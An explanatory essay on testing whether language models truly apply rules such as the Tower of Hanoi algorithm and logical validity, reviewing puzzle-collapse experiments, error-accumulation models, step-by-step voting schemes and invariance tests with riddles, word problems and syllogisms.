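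One objection Block considers uses this distinction against his machine. If we ignore the interference, people could keep up a sensible conversation forever, but the machine could not, because it has nothing to say once its stored conversations run out. Block readily accepts this. But he says nobody can state the difference without separating the mechanisms that process language from those for memory and motivation. A claim about competence is therefore already a claim about internal mechanisms.

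Behaviour can still be evidence that a system follows a rule, if we look at which questions it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a machine adds by the school method but makes a random slip in one column out of every thousand. It gets 98 per cent of twenty-digit sums right, whether the carries are short or long. A machine that lacks the rule and looks back only four columns to work out each carry does better on random sums, getting 99.93 per cent right, but it fails on all the sums with the longest carries. Random slips should be scattered across questions of equal length, and they should often disappear when the system tries again. Errors from a missing rule are concentrated where the heuristic fails, and they recur on every attempt.

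The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can blame every failure on performance so that no evidence counts against the claim of competence. Using the distinction honestly requires identifying the interference, removing it and showing that the failures go away. For example, if a model breaks off because it has reached a limit on answer length, raising the limit should help, and the limit was not the reason if the model still fails when it has ample room to finish.

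It isn't always clear what counts as interference. Block notes that memory might be so bound up with the mechanisms of language that it makes no sense to imagine unlimited memory with those mechanisms unchanged. Language models have a similar problem. It is natural to treat a short answer limit as outside interference, because the developer can raise it without changing the model's weights. But the fixed amount of computation behind each piece of text is part of the model's design. The claim that a model could follow a chain of 299 comparisons in a single pass if it had more layers is therefore about the competence of a different model.

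## Carrying out a simple algorithm without fail

Someone who knows how to add can add numbers of any length, given enough paper and patience, because the method is the same for every column. Writing a list backwards also takes one easily applied rule that covers every case. So does the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This suggests testing whether a language model has such a rule by checking that it gets the right answer at any length, apart from slips.

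Allowing for slips makes the results much harder to interpret, because a long task gives a model many chances to slip.

### What slips alone would do

A player can move ten discs by moving the top nine to the spare peg, moving the largest disc, and then moving the nine back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A player can also find each move without planning, by writing the move's number in binary and counting the zeros at the right-hand end. If there are no zeros, the smallest disc moves. If there is one, the second smallest moves, and so on. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third smallest disc moves. Each disc always goes round the pegs in the same direction, which determines where it lands.

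Suppose a model follows this rule but has the same small chance of getting each move wrong, whatever happened on earlier moves. Its chance of a perfect run is its accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move | 99.99% accurate per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
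| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time usually solves the Tower of Hanoi with five discs and almost never solves it with ten. Plotted against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

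One failure at the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves, is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule. A model that has the rule and gets 99.9 per cent of moves right will still fail 64 per cent of the time, while a model without it will almost always fail. If the two were equally likely beforehand, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the rule only to 39 per cent. Failing 25 times out of 25 would rule out 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks the rule, because a model that has it and gets 1 per cent of moves wrong would almost certainly fail all 25 too.

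As with the adding machines in the previous section, it is more informative to look at which moves go wrong, since random slips can fall on any move, while a gap in the rule keeps causing errors on the same ones. A tester can also check whether slips occur at a constant rate per move. If they do, the accuracy at one puzzle length determines the accuracy at every other length, and the first wrong move should come about as early in a long puzzle as in a short one.

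### The 2025 puzzle experiments

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start on opposite sides of a gap and have to change places by sliding and jumping, without going backwards. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange a stack of blocks. A simulator checked every move. The reasoning models were o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

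All the models did worse as the puzzles grew and eventually scored near zero. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models, though on the smallest puzzles the ordinary versions did about as well or better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but with eight or more discs, hardly any of the solutions in its chain of thought were right.

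A constant error rate per move can't account for a drop that steep. A model that completes 31 moves 95 per cent of the time would, at the same error rate, complete 255 moves about 66 per cent of the time. Each move must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

The models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles got bigger, but got shorter again close to the point of collapse, even though most runs were well below the length limit. If the models were only making slips, there would be no reason to expect this shortening. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

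In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Hanoi and Checkers Jumping into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before. We'd expect this if they already knew the method and went wrong in executing it, but the team found it surprising, since working out a solution should take more computation than following one. The result counts against the idea that the models failed because they couldn't find the algorithm, but it leaves open whether they can apply it.

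The most awkward result for a defender of the models is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disc puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve discs. The standard solution for twelve discs begins by moving the ten smallest to the peg where they would finish in the ten-disc puzzle. Its first 1,023 moves are therefore the ten-disc solution, so Claude went wrong on moves that it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. Establishing this takes many runs, because the position of the first error varies widely. If the first error comes at move 100 on average, about a tenth of runs will fail within the first ten moves.

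Claude could also solve the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but not a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training because they are scarcer on the web. That may be right, but River Crossing also requires a search through possible boatloads, whereas a rule determines each move in Hanoi. A model could fail at the search and still be able to follow an algorithm.

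### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that test design caused most of these failures. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes 41,000 tokens for twelve discs and 82,000 for thirteen. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the full list for thirteen discs or more, so failing there doesn't show whether it can reason.

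The list for eight discs, though, takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In a rerun that someone posted on Twitter, a model stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued and that it wanted "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could well explain part of the fall in effort. But it doesn't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues also describe inside the lists, such as those around move 100 of the ten-disc puzzle, because a list that is cut short is still correct up to that point.

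River Crossing had a worse fault. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test marked models as failing when they didn't find one, so those results are worthless. The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, however, so removing the unsolvable sizes still leaves the failures on smaller puzzles. Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, which is much harder than finding any sequence that works, although the simulator would have accepted either.

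These corrections matter, but none of them explains the collapse on Hanoi between five and nine discs.

### Newer models

If Bubeck is right that models from GPT-5.5 on are free of the fault, much of this applies only to older models. Quanta Magazine quotes no measurements to support his claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati told the magazine that the Apple team had instead exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have extended it. If a quirk of training caused the collapse, models without the quirk should make errors only at a low, steady rate until they reach the output limit. If models have a horizon, their accuracy per move should still fall, but at a greater length than before. Rerunning the solvable puzzles with more discs and publishing the errors move by move would help decide between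 the two explanations.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on similar puzzles, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. All six came out before GPT-5.5, so the results don't test Bubeck's claim. Every model solved the two easiest levels of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level even though it had the best record across all the puzzles, at about 80 per cent. The levels are meant to be comparable across puzzles, so these results are difficult to compare with disc counts from other experiments.

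Utsho and colleagues give a formula for the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which roughly doubles with each added disc. A model that follows the rule but has a constant chance of error on each move will therefore collapse abruptly as discs are added. For this puzzle, they are wrong to assume that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually while pattern matching would collapse abruptly.

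### Errors that build up

After testing models on multiplication and similar tasks, Dziri and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models lack the power to chain simple operations together. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, point out that writing a chain of thought provably increases that power. They propose that models instead fail at long tasks because of small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. In the middle of a long addition, a model should attend to two digits and a carry. If it also gives a little weight to each of the other digits, the combined effect may change the answer.

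Their model of this rests on four assumptions.

- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small network that differs only slightly from an ideal one, which never makes a mistake.
- The difference between the two produces an error in the numbers from which the model chooses its next token. The choice is still correct as long as this error stays below a threshold.
- The largest error in an answer varies randomly from one input to another. It has *q* independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero, where *q* is roughly the number of plausible wrong choices.
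- The typical size of this error is proportional to the length of the task, *c*, because similar tokens push the result in the same direction.

An answer is right if its largest error stays below the threshold. The probability of this is

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* measures the noise relative to the threshold. The gamma functions Γ and γ are standard, and their ratio here is the probability that *q* squared random errors add up to less than a given limit. Length appears as a square because the errors are squared before they are added.

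When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). If *r* is 0.0001, then *rc*² is 1 at length 100, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. At length 50, *rc*² is 0.25, and the accuracy is 1 − e^(−4), or 98 per cent. The last column below is for a model that makes independent slips at a constant rate and has the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Errors that build up | Independent slips |
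|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors build up, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, because an error affects the answer only once it is large enough to select a different token. A model has to choose one of a limited set of tokens, and choosing the right one removes any small error that came before, much as rounding does.

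This shape is closer to what happened in the Apple experiments. With *q* = 2, a model that completes 31 moves 95 per cent of the time would complete 255 only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if slips were independent. But this shape doesn't explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve discs than with ten, at least if length means the number of moves written so far.

### Testing the formula

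Raju and Netrapalli tested three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight tasks. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length, and told the models not to use code. The tasks were:

- reversing a list;
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding another;
- choosing items from a list to get the largest sum without taking neighbours;
- the Tower of Hanoi;
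- ordinary addition;
- addition by a prescribed method;
- binary addition;
- multiplying 7,869 by a longer number.

Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of discs at ten and asked for the first *c* moves. They labelled the discs in random order to stop models from reciting a solution, and supplied the binary rule to rule out failure to find the method as an explanation for errors. Accuracy still fell along the curve as *c* grew. Their fitted values imply that DeepSeek R1 gets the whole list right half the time at about 37 moves, Gemini Flash at about 69 and Gemini Pro at about 130. None of them would be likely to complete the full solution, which takes 1,023 moves.

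The formula also fitted most of the other results, while the formula for independent slips did badly. The first formula failed completely for Gemini Pro doing ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods at different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and requires the model to split each number into digits, reverse the digits, pair them up, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the result, writing down every stage. With this prompt, the formula fitted Gemini Pro's results too.

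If Gemini Pro does switch methods, as suspected, that counts against the claim that it has the rule for addition, since anyone who had the rule would have no reason to change methods between, say, twelve digits and twenty. The evidence for switching is indirect, however. Forcing the model to use one method made its results more regular, but nobody observed it switching methods without that constraint.

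The prescribed method helped the other two models add longer numbers. The fitted length at which DeepSeek R1 is right half the time rises from about 19 digits with ordinary addition to 36 with the method, and Gemini Flash's rises from about 20 to 27. Shojaee and colleagues had found no benefit from supplying an algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that the addition prompt made the models write out each stage, while the models solving the Tower of Hanoi presumably knew the procedure already and had to produce the same list of moves either way.

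### Whether a good fit shows that the model has the rule

Raju and Netrapalli's formula assumes that the model is a slightly imperfect copy of a network that does the task correctly. For Hanoi, at least, they say the fit is evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning, which comes close to saying that the model has the rules and merely suffers from noise. But how far the fit supports their assumption depends on how well other assumptions would have fitted.

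Two adjustable numbers are enough to fit many curves that start near 100 per cent and then fall. The tests also don't establish how errors build up. The fit is equally good on average if the typical error grows with the square root of length, as it would if errors at different positions were unrelated. Raju and Netrapalli prefer errors proportional to length because they can then interpret *q* as a small number of wrong choices. But Gemini Pro's fitted *q* for addition by the prescribed method is 0.56, which is hard to interpret this way because the number of wrong choices must be whole.

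The larger difficulty is that the formula predicts how many answers will be wrong at each length but not which ones. Averages over random inputs can't distinguish random slips from a method that, like the four-column adding machine, misses long carries. Sorting the additions of each length by their longest carry and comparing the error rates could help tell the two apart. Anyone can do this with the data Raju and Netrapalli have published, but long carries are rare in random sums, so the comparison might need new prompts.

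Their last experiment is better evidence about the rule than the fit is. If attention to irrelevant digits causes the errors, marking each digit with its place should reduce them. They asked Gemini Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, went with *x*². Flash then did better than Gemini Pro did with the ordinary prompt, and its fitted half-way length rose from about 8 digits to about 17. So at least some of Flash's failures seem to be failures of performance. The remaining failures need another explanation, since accuracy with the new prompt also falls as the numbers get longer.

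### One step at a time

A more drastic way to remove the interference is to split the task into single steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) did this for Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the correct strategy in every prompt. A program gave the model the current position and prompted it for one move and the resulting position. The program then made a fresh call with the new position, so the model never saw its earlier work. Models generally got further this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, where it did better with no limit on the number of moves before each restart.

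On Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. A run of 4,095 moves would almost certainly fail at that rate, but the program can request each move several times until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. Suppose 8 per cent of answers are wrong and all the wrong answers name the same move. With a required lead of five votes, the program accepts a wrong move about once in 200,000 moves, so all 4,095 moves are correct 98 per cent of the time. A lead of eight would be enough for a million moves. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a similar scheme, with an extra filter to discard suspicious responses, for a Hanoi run of more than a million moves.

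The results for Checkers Jumping were different. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but starting at twelve checkers a side, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 did the same at fifteen. Voting makes this worse. If a model gets a move wrong 60 per cent of the time and its wrong votes agree, the wrong answer will be the first to lead by five votes 88 per cent of the time. An overall error rate hides this concentration of errors in a few moves, which looks much more like a gap in the rule than like random slips. The difficult moves also varied from model to model, so the puzzle alone didn't make them difficult.

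Accuracy on the most difficult moves improved when Pushkin and Abbé asked the models for the next eight moves instead of one. They also combined these multi-move forecasts from the current position and the one before it, rejecting any that disagreed with moves already made. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with thirteen checkers a side, which takes 195 moves, whereas asking for one move at a time failed beyond eleven. Whether the model applied the strategy correctly therefore depended on both the position and how many moves it was writing at once.

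According to Pushkin and Abbé, Sinha and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline on long tasks to earlier mistakes. A model continues the text in front of it, so errors in that text make further errors more likely. In a test where one wrong move fails the whole run, this could explain the first mistake in a final list only if the model had already made mistakes while drafting the list in its chain of thought. Pushkin and Abbé found the opposite effect in GPT-5.2. When its first move in a block of eight was right, the rest were much more reliable. This may be partly because some stretches of the puzzle are easier than others, which would tend to make the first move and the later ones right together.

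Splitting the task into single steps gives very reliable results, but the model produces them together with an outside program that stores the position, counts the moves and determines when to stop. A million correct moves show that the model, with voting, can apply the rule once from each of a million positions, but not that it can carry out the whole sequence by itself, which is what the original experiment tested.

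### What a pass shows, and what code shows

A long run without errors by a bare model would be strong evidence that it applies a general procedure, since very few alternatives could produce one. The strength of this evidence depends on the inputs. The usual Hanoi puzzle has only one shortest solution for each number of discs, and a model may have seen it written out. Random labels prevent verbatim recitation, but the model could still recall the standard sequence and substitute the new labels. Starting from a random legal position would be a better control. Ten discs have 3^10, or 59,049, legal positions, because each disc can be on any of the three pegs and the rules fix the order of the discs on each peg. For addition, the test should include the long carries discussed earlier.

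Passing the test also shows reliability only at the lengths tested. A model that adds hundred-digit numbers without a mistake may do much worse with two hundred digits, as the formula for accumulated errors would predict.

Writing a program that solves the puzzle is different from carrying out the moves. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a function that prints the solution for fifteen discs. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise accuracy figure. The correct function works for any number of discs, so a model that writes it has produced the general rule, though it may have recalled the rule because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. When someone runs the function, the computer makes the 32,767 moves. These models can write a rule that they themselves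 apply correctly only for a limited number of steps.

A system that writes and runs code is the obvious choice for someone who needs the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, and it meets Linzen's requirement that a system apply an algorithm reliably. The code would be stronger evidence about the model if the puzzle were less familiar. For example, if the rules forbid direct moves between the first and third pegs, moving ten discs from the first peg to the third takes 59,048 moves, and the textbook program breaks the rules on its second move.

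## Giving the same answer when wording and content change

An invariance test changes a problem in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks that the answer stays the same. For example, repainting the discs in the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the solution, but forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs changes most of it. An argument's validity depends on its form, so changing the names, the numbers or the topic can't make a valid argument invalid, and neither can replacing a believable conclusion with an absurd one. Someone who applies a rule of logic should therefore give the same verdict after any of these changes.

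### Two kinds of change

A system can pass an invariance test by ignoring the question. A program that calls every argument invalid will give the same answer however often the wording changes. A tester therefore also needs small changes that ought to alter the answer. Consider three arguments:

- All birds have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers.
- All blargs are zimons, and glorps are blargs, so glorps are zimons.
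- All birds have feathers, and robins have feathers, so robins are birds.

The argument that concludes that robins have feathers has the same form as the one about glorps, and both are valid. The argument that concludes "robins are birds" uses almost the same words as the other robin argument and has a true conclusion, but it is invalid. Replacing "robins" with "angels in paintings" shows why. A system that accepts any argument with a true conclusion will accept both robin arguments, and one that always answers "invalid" will reject all three.

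Real models can give consistent answers that are often wrong. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each syllogism appeared in its original form, with nonsense words, with the premises in the opposite order, and with both changes. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions 92 per cent of the time, about as often as some of the best models, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that it called about 14 of the 160 arguments valid, when 76 were.

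### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested whether models notice a small change that should alter the answer. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and turned them into "riddle riddles" by changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

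Nine models answered every question ten times, each time in a new session and with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the answers, and a person who marked 240 of them agreed closely with it. Unintended answers counted as correct if they worked, such as saying that three girls stayed dry under one umbrella because it was big. A hundred adults at Princeton University also answered six questions each.

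| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered question wrong, 90.8 per cent of the time they had treated it as a trick question. People mostly made the opposite mistake of taking real riddles too literally.

The models may have remembered the genuine riddles. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, but that alone is weak evidence that they relied on memory, because a better model might do both. However, the better a model remembered a riddle, the worse it did on the altered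 version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 43 per cent. General ability can't easily explain that, since it should help with both versions.

A model that has memorised a riddle can still avoid the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still got 86 per cent of the altered questions right. It looked for a trick in about 3 per cent of them, while every other model did so in more than a third. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used an extended reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini's default included a chain of thought, that could partly explain its results.

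The comparison with people is less even than it looks in the table. Each person saw three genuine riddles and three altered ones in random order, so they could notice that some of the questions had no trick. The models received each question alone, and it often ended "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues also discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had evidently memorised. A fairer version would give the models six mixed questions in one session. Even so, eight of the nine models often treated a question as a riddle because it resembled one, when its wording gave a plain answer.

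### What pairs show that averages hide

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems and one variant of each, changed in a way that should not affect whether it answers correctly.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The model's accuracy is 95 per cent on the originals and 76 per cent on the variants, and it gets both right in 75 per cent of the pairs. If it had learned the rule and only slipped now and then, it should get only the original right about as often as only the variant. Instead, only the original was right in 40 pairs, and only the variant in 2. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in two billion tests. The 2 pairs where only the variant was right suggest that slips are rare, so something else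 probably explains most of the 40. The variants might be harder, for instance because they use larger numbers. The tester can check this by examining those 40 pairs, which can't be identified from the averages alone.

Averages can also completely hide a failure to answer consistently. A model might score 76 per cent on 200 original problems and 76 per cent on their variants. If it solves the same 152 problems each time, it passes 76 per cent of pairs. If it solves 104 in both versions, 48 only in the original and 48 only in the variant, it passes 52 per cent.

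Poddar and colleagues report a real case nearly as striking. They asked models to judge whether syllogisms were valid, with and without an instruction to think step by step, which has no bearing on validity. In 6,720 comparisons, models were right only without the instruction 389 times and only with it 374 times. Average accuracy differed by 0.2 percentage points, but 11 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Any invariance test should therefore include a control that asks the identical question twice, to measure how much of the change is random.

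### Names, numbers and an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known invariance tests for mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets, each with one version of every question. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

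The variation in scores between question sets, which GSM-Symbolic emphasises, is about what chance would produce. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread shows that the model makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average score.

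More tellingly, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical new versions. One possible explanation is that the original questions were in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. For some models, including GPT-4o, the overall drop from the original questions was negligible, so this failure was already far from universal in 2024.

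Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Adding that five of the eggs are brown should not change the answer, but a model that subtracts every number in the question will answer $8. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

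Some of this may happen because word problems written for schools usually contain only numbers that matter, so a model trained on thousands of them could reasonably treat the brown eggs as relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly addressed this by putting solved examples with similar irrelevant clauses in the prompt. Those examples should have corrected the assumption, but the models still struggled.

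The original problems with added clauses are not public, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, which studies the failure inside Llama 3.3 70B. Adjusting the strength of a small group of the model's components corrected about half of the answers that the added clause had made the model get wrong. In those cases, the model seems to have been able to solve the problem but the clause interfered, so the errors were at least partly failures of performance.

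These experiments on the irrelevant clause all used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar test for code, included newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to follow a program's logic through several files to predict its output. All seven models did worse after the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs without changing the logic.

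### Changed conventions and reversed facts

Changing one of a rule's conventions is another way to test whether a model has learned the rule or only familiar examples of it. In ordinary arithmetic, 38 + 45 is 83. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits add up to 84. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure, but having memorized many ordinary sums helps little. GPT-4's accuracy dropped when Wu and colleagues made changes of this kind in the 2023 experiments mentioned earlier, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, and a model that has misunderstood the new convention may apply the wrong rule perfectly. A tester should first check that the model understands the new base by asking it to count from 1 to 20 in it.

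In *The reversal curse*, which Fascendini and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". This is mostly evidence about memory rather than logic, even though each statement follows from the other if A and B name the same thing. A model that has seen only "A is B" in training has to retrieve that sentence before it can infer anything from it, and a question about B may not bring it up. A test of the inference therefore has to include the fact in the prompt.

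Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They gave models an unfinished sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and asked them to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Even the models of that period nearly always reversed the stated relation correctly, including when the premise was absurd.

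### Believable conclusions

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on judgements of validity a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues give this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Many people accept this argument, but hardly anyone accepts it when "are professors" replaces "write essays". Both versions are invalid, because the premises could be true even if no students wrote essays or were professors. In a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted about 90 per cent of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

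Lampinen and colleagues found that every model they tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, as people do. The best models in the later study by Poddar and colleagues hardly did this. The gap in the table is accuracy when believability agrees with validity minus accuracy when they conflict. The bottom row is calculated from the make-up of the test.

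| | Right | Same verdict on all four versions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.0% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 89.0% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 66.2% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 75.0% | +46.9 |
| Program that always says "invalid" | 52.5% | 100% | +52.4 |

The large gaps that Poddar and colleagues interpret as belief bias could also come from a tendency to answer "invalid". They counted conclusions in nonsense words as unbelievable, which left 64 invalid arguments among the 82 where believability and validity agreed and only 20 among the 78 where they conflicted. A program that ignored the content and always answered "invalid" would therefore have the largest gap of all. DeepSeek's smaller gap may have the same cause, since nearly all its mistakes were rejections of valid arguments.

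A set with equal numbers of each combination avoids this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes such a set, 960 syllogisms used in a competition, on which always answering "invalid" produces no gap. Small models still show content effects. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), by another team in the competition, reports a strong effect in Qwen 3 4B. The team got better results when the model translated each syllogism into a formula and a logic prover determined whether it was valid. Writing out the steps does not always help. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models often write what looks like a derivation but still give the plausible answer.

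The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are strong evidence that it responds to the form of these arguments. Neither a habit of saying "invalid" nor a preference for believable conclusions could produce them. The model may still not work out each verdict, since there are only 256 forms of syllogism and it could remember which are valid. But to use a memorised list, it would have to recognise the same form in sentences about robins and about glorps. That would count as reasoning on the account that defines reasoning as applying a rule to form. The list would not help with longer arguments, which have too many possible forms to memorise.

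### Answers that constrain one another

Logic also connects the answers to different questions. A statement and its negation can't both be true. The conditional "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other" implies its contrapositive, that a card without a 3 has no D, but not its converse, that a card with a 3 has a D. A good test includes both, because a model that answers yes to every question will get the contrapositive right.

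The psychologist Peter Wason based a famous puzzle on this difference. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Lampinen and colleagues found that models also did better with realistic rules and were generally more accurate than people on the task.

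Comparisons allow a stricter check. If a model answers that Ann is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cat, it must also answer that Ann is taller than Cat to be consistent. Five people make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 ways to answer who is taller in every pair, but only 120 of them match a possible order of heights. Random answers would therefore be consistent about 12 per cent of the time. With eight people, they would be consistent about once in 6,700 attempts.

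Consistency tests don't need an answer key. If a model answers yes to both a claim and its negation, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Testers can therefore use them on open questions, where no source could have supplied the answers. Similar rules apply to degrees of belief. However, consistent answers can still be false. A model that ranked people's heights by the alphabetical order of their names would never contradict itself, but it would often be wrong.

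### When people fail too

Changing the content of syllogisms or Wason's card task can change people's answers, so either people don't reason or a model's failure on the same test doesn't show that it can't. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, raise this objection using everyday problems. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people are asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79 per cent of people chose it. When the problem was about stew, fewer than 1 per cent chose "colder".

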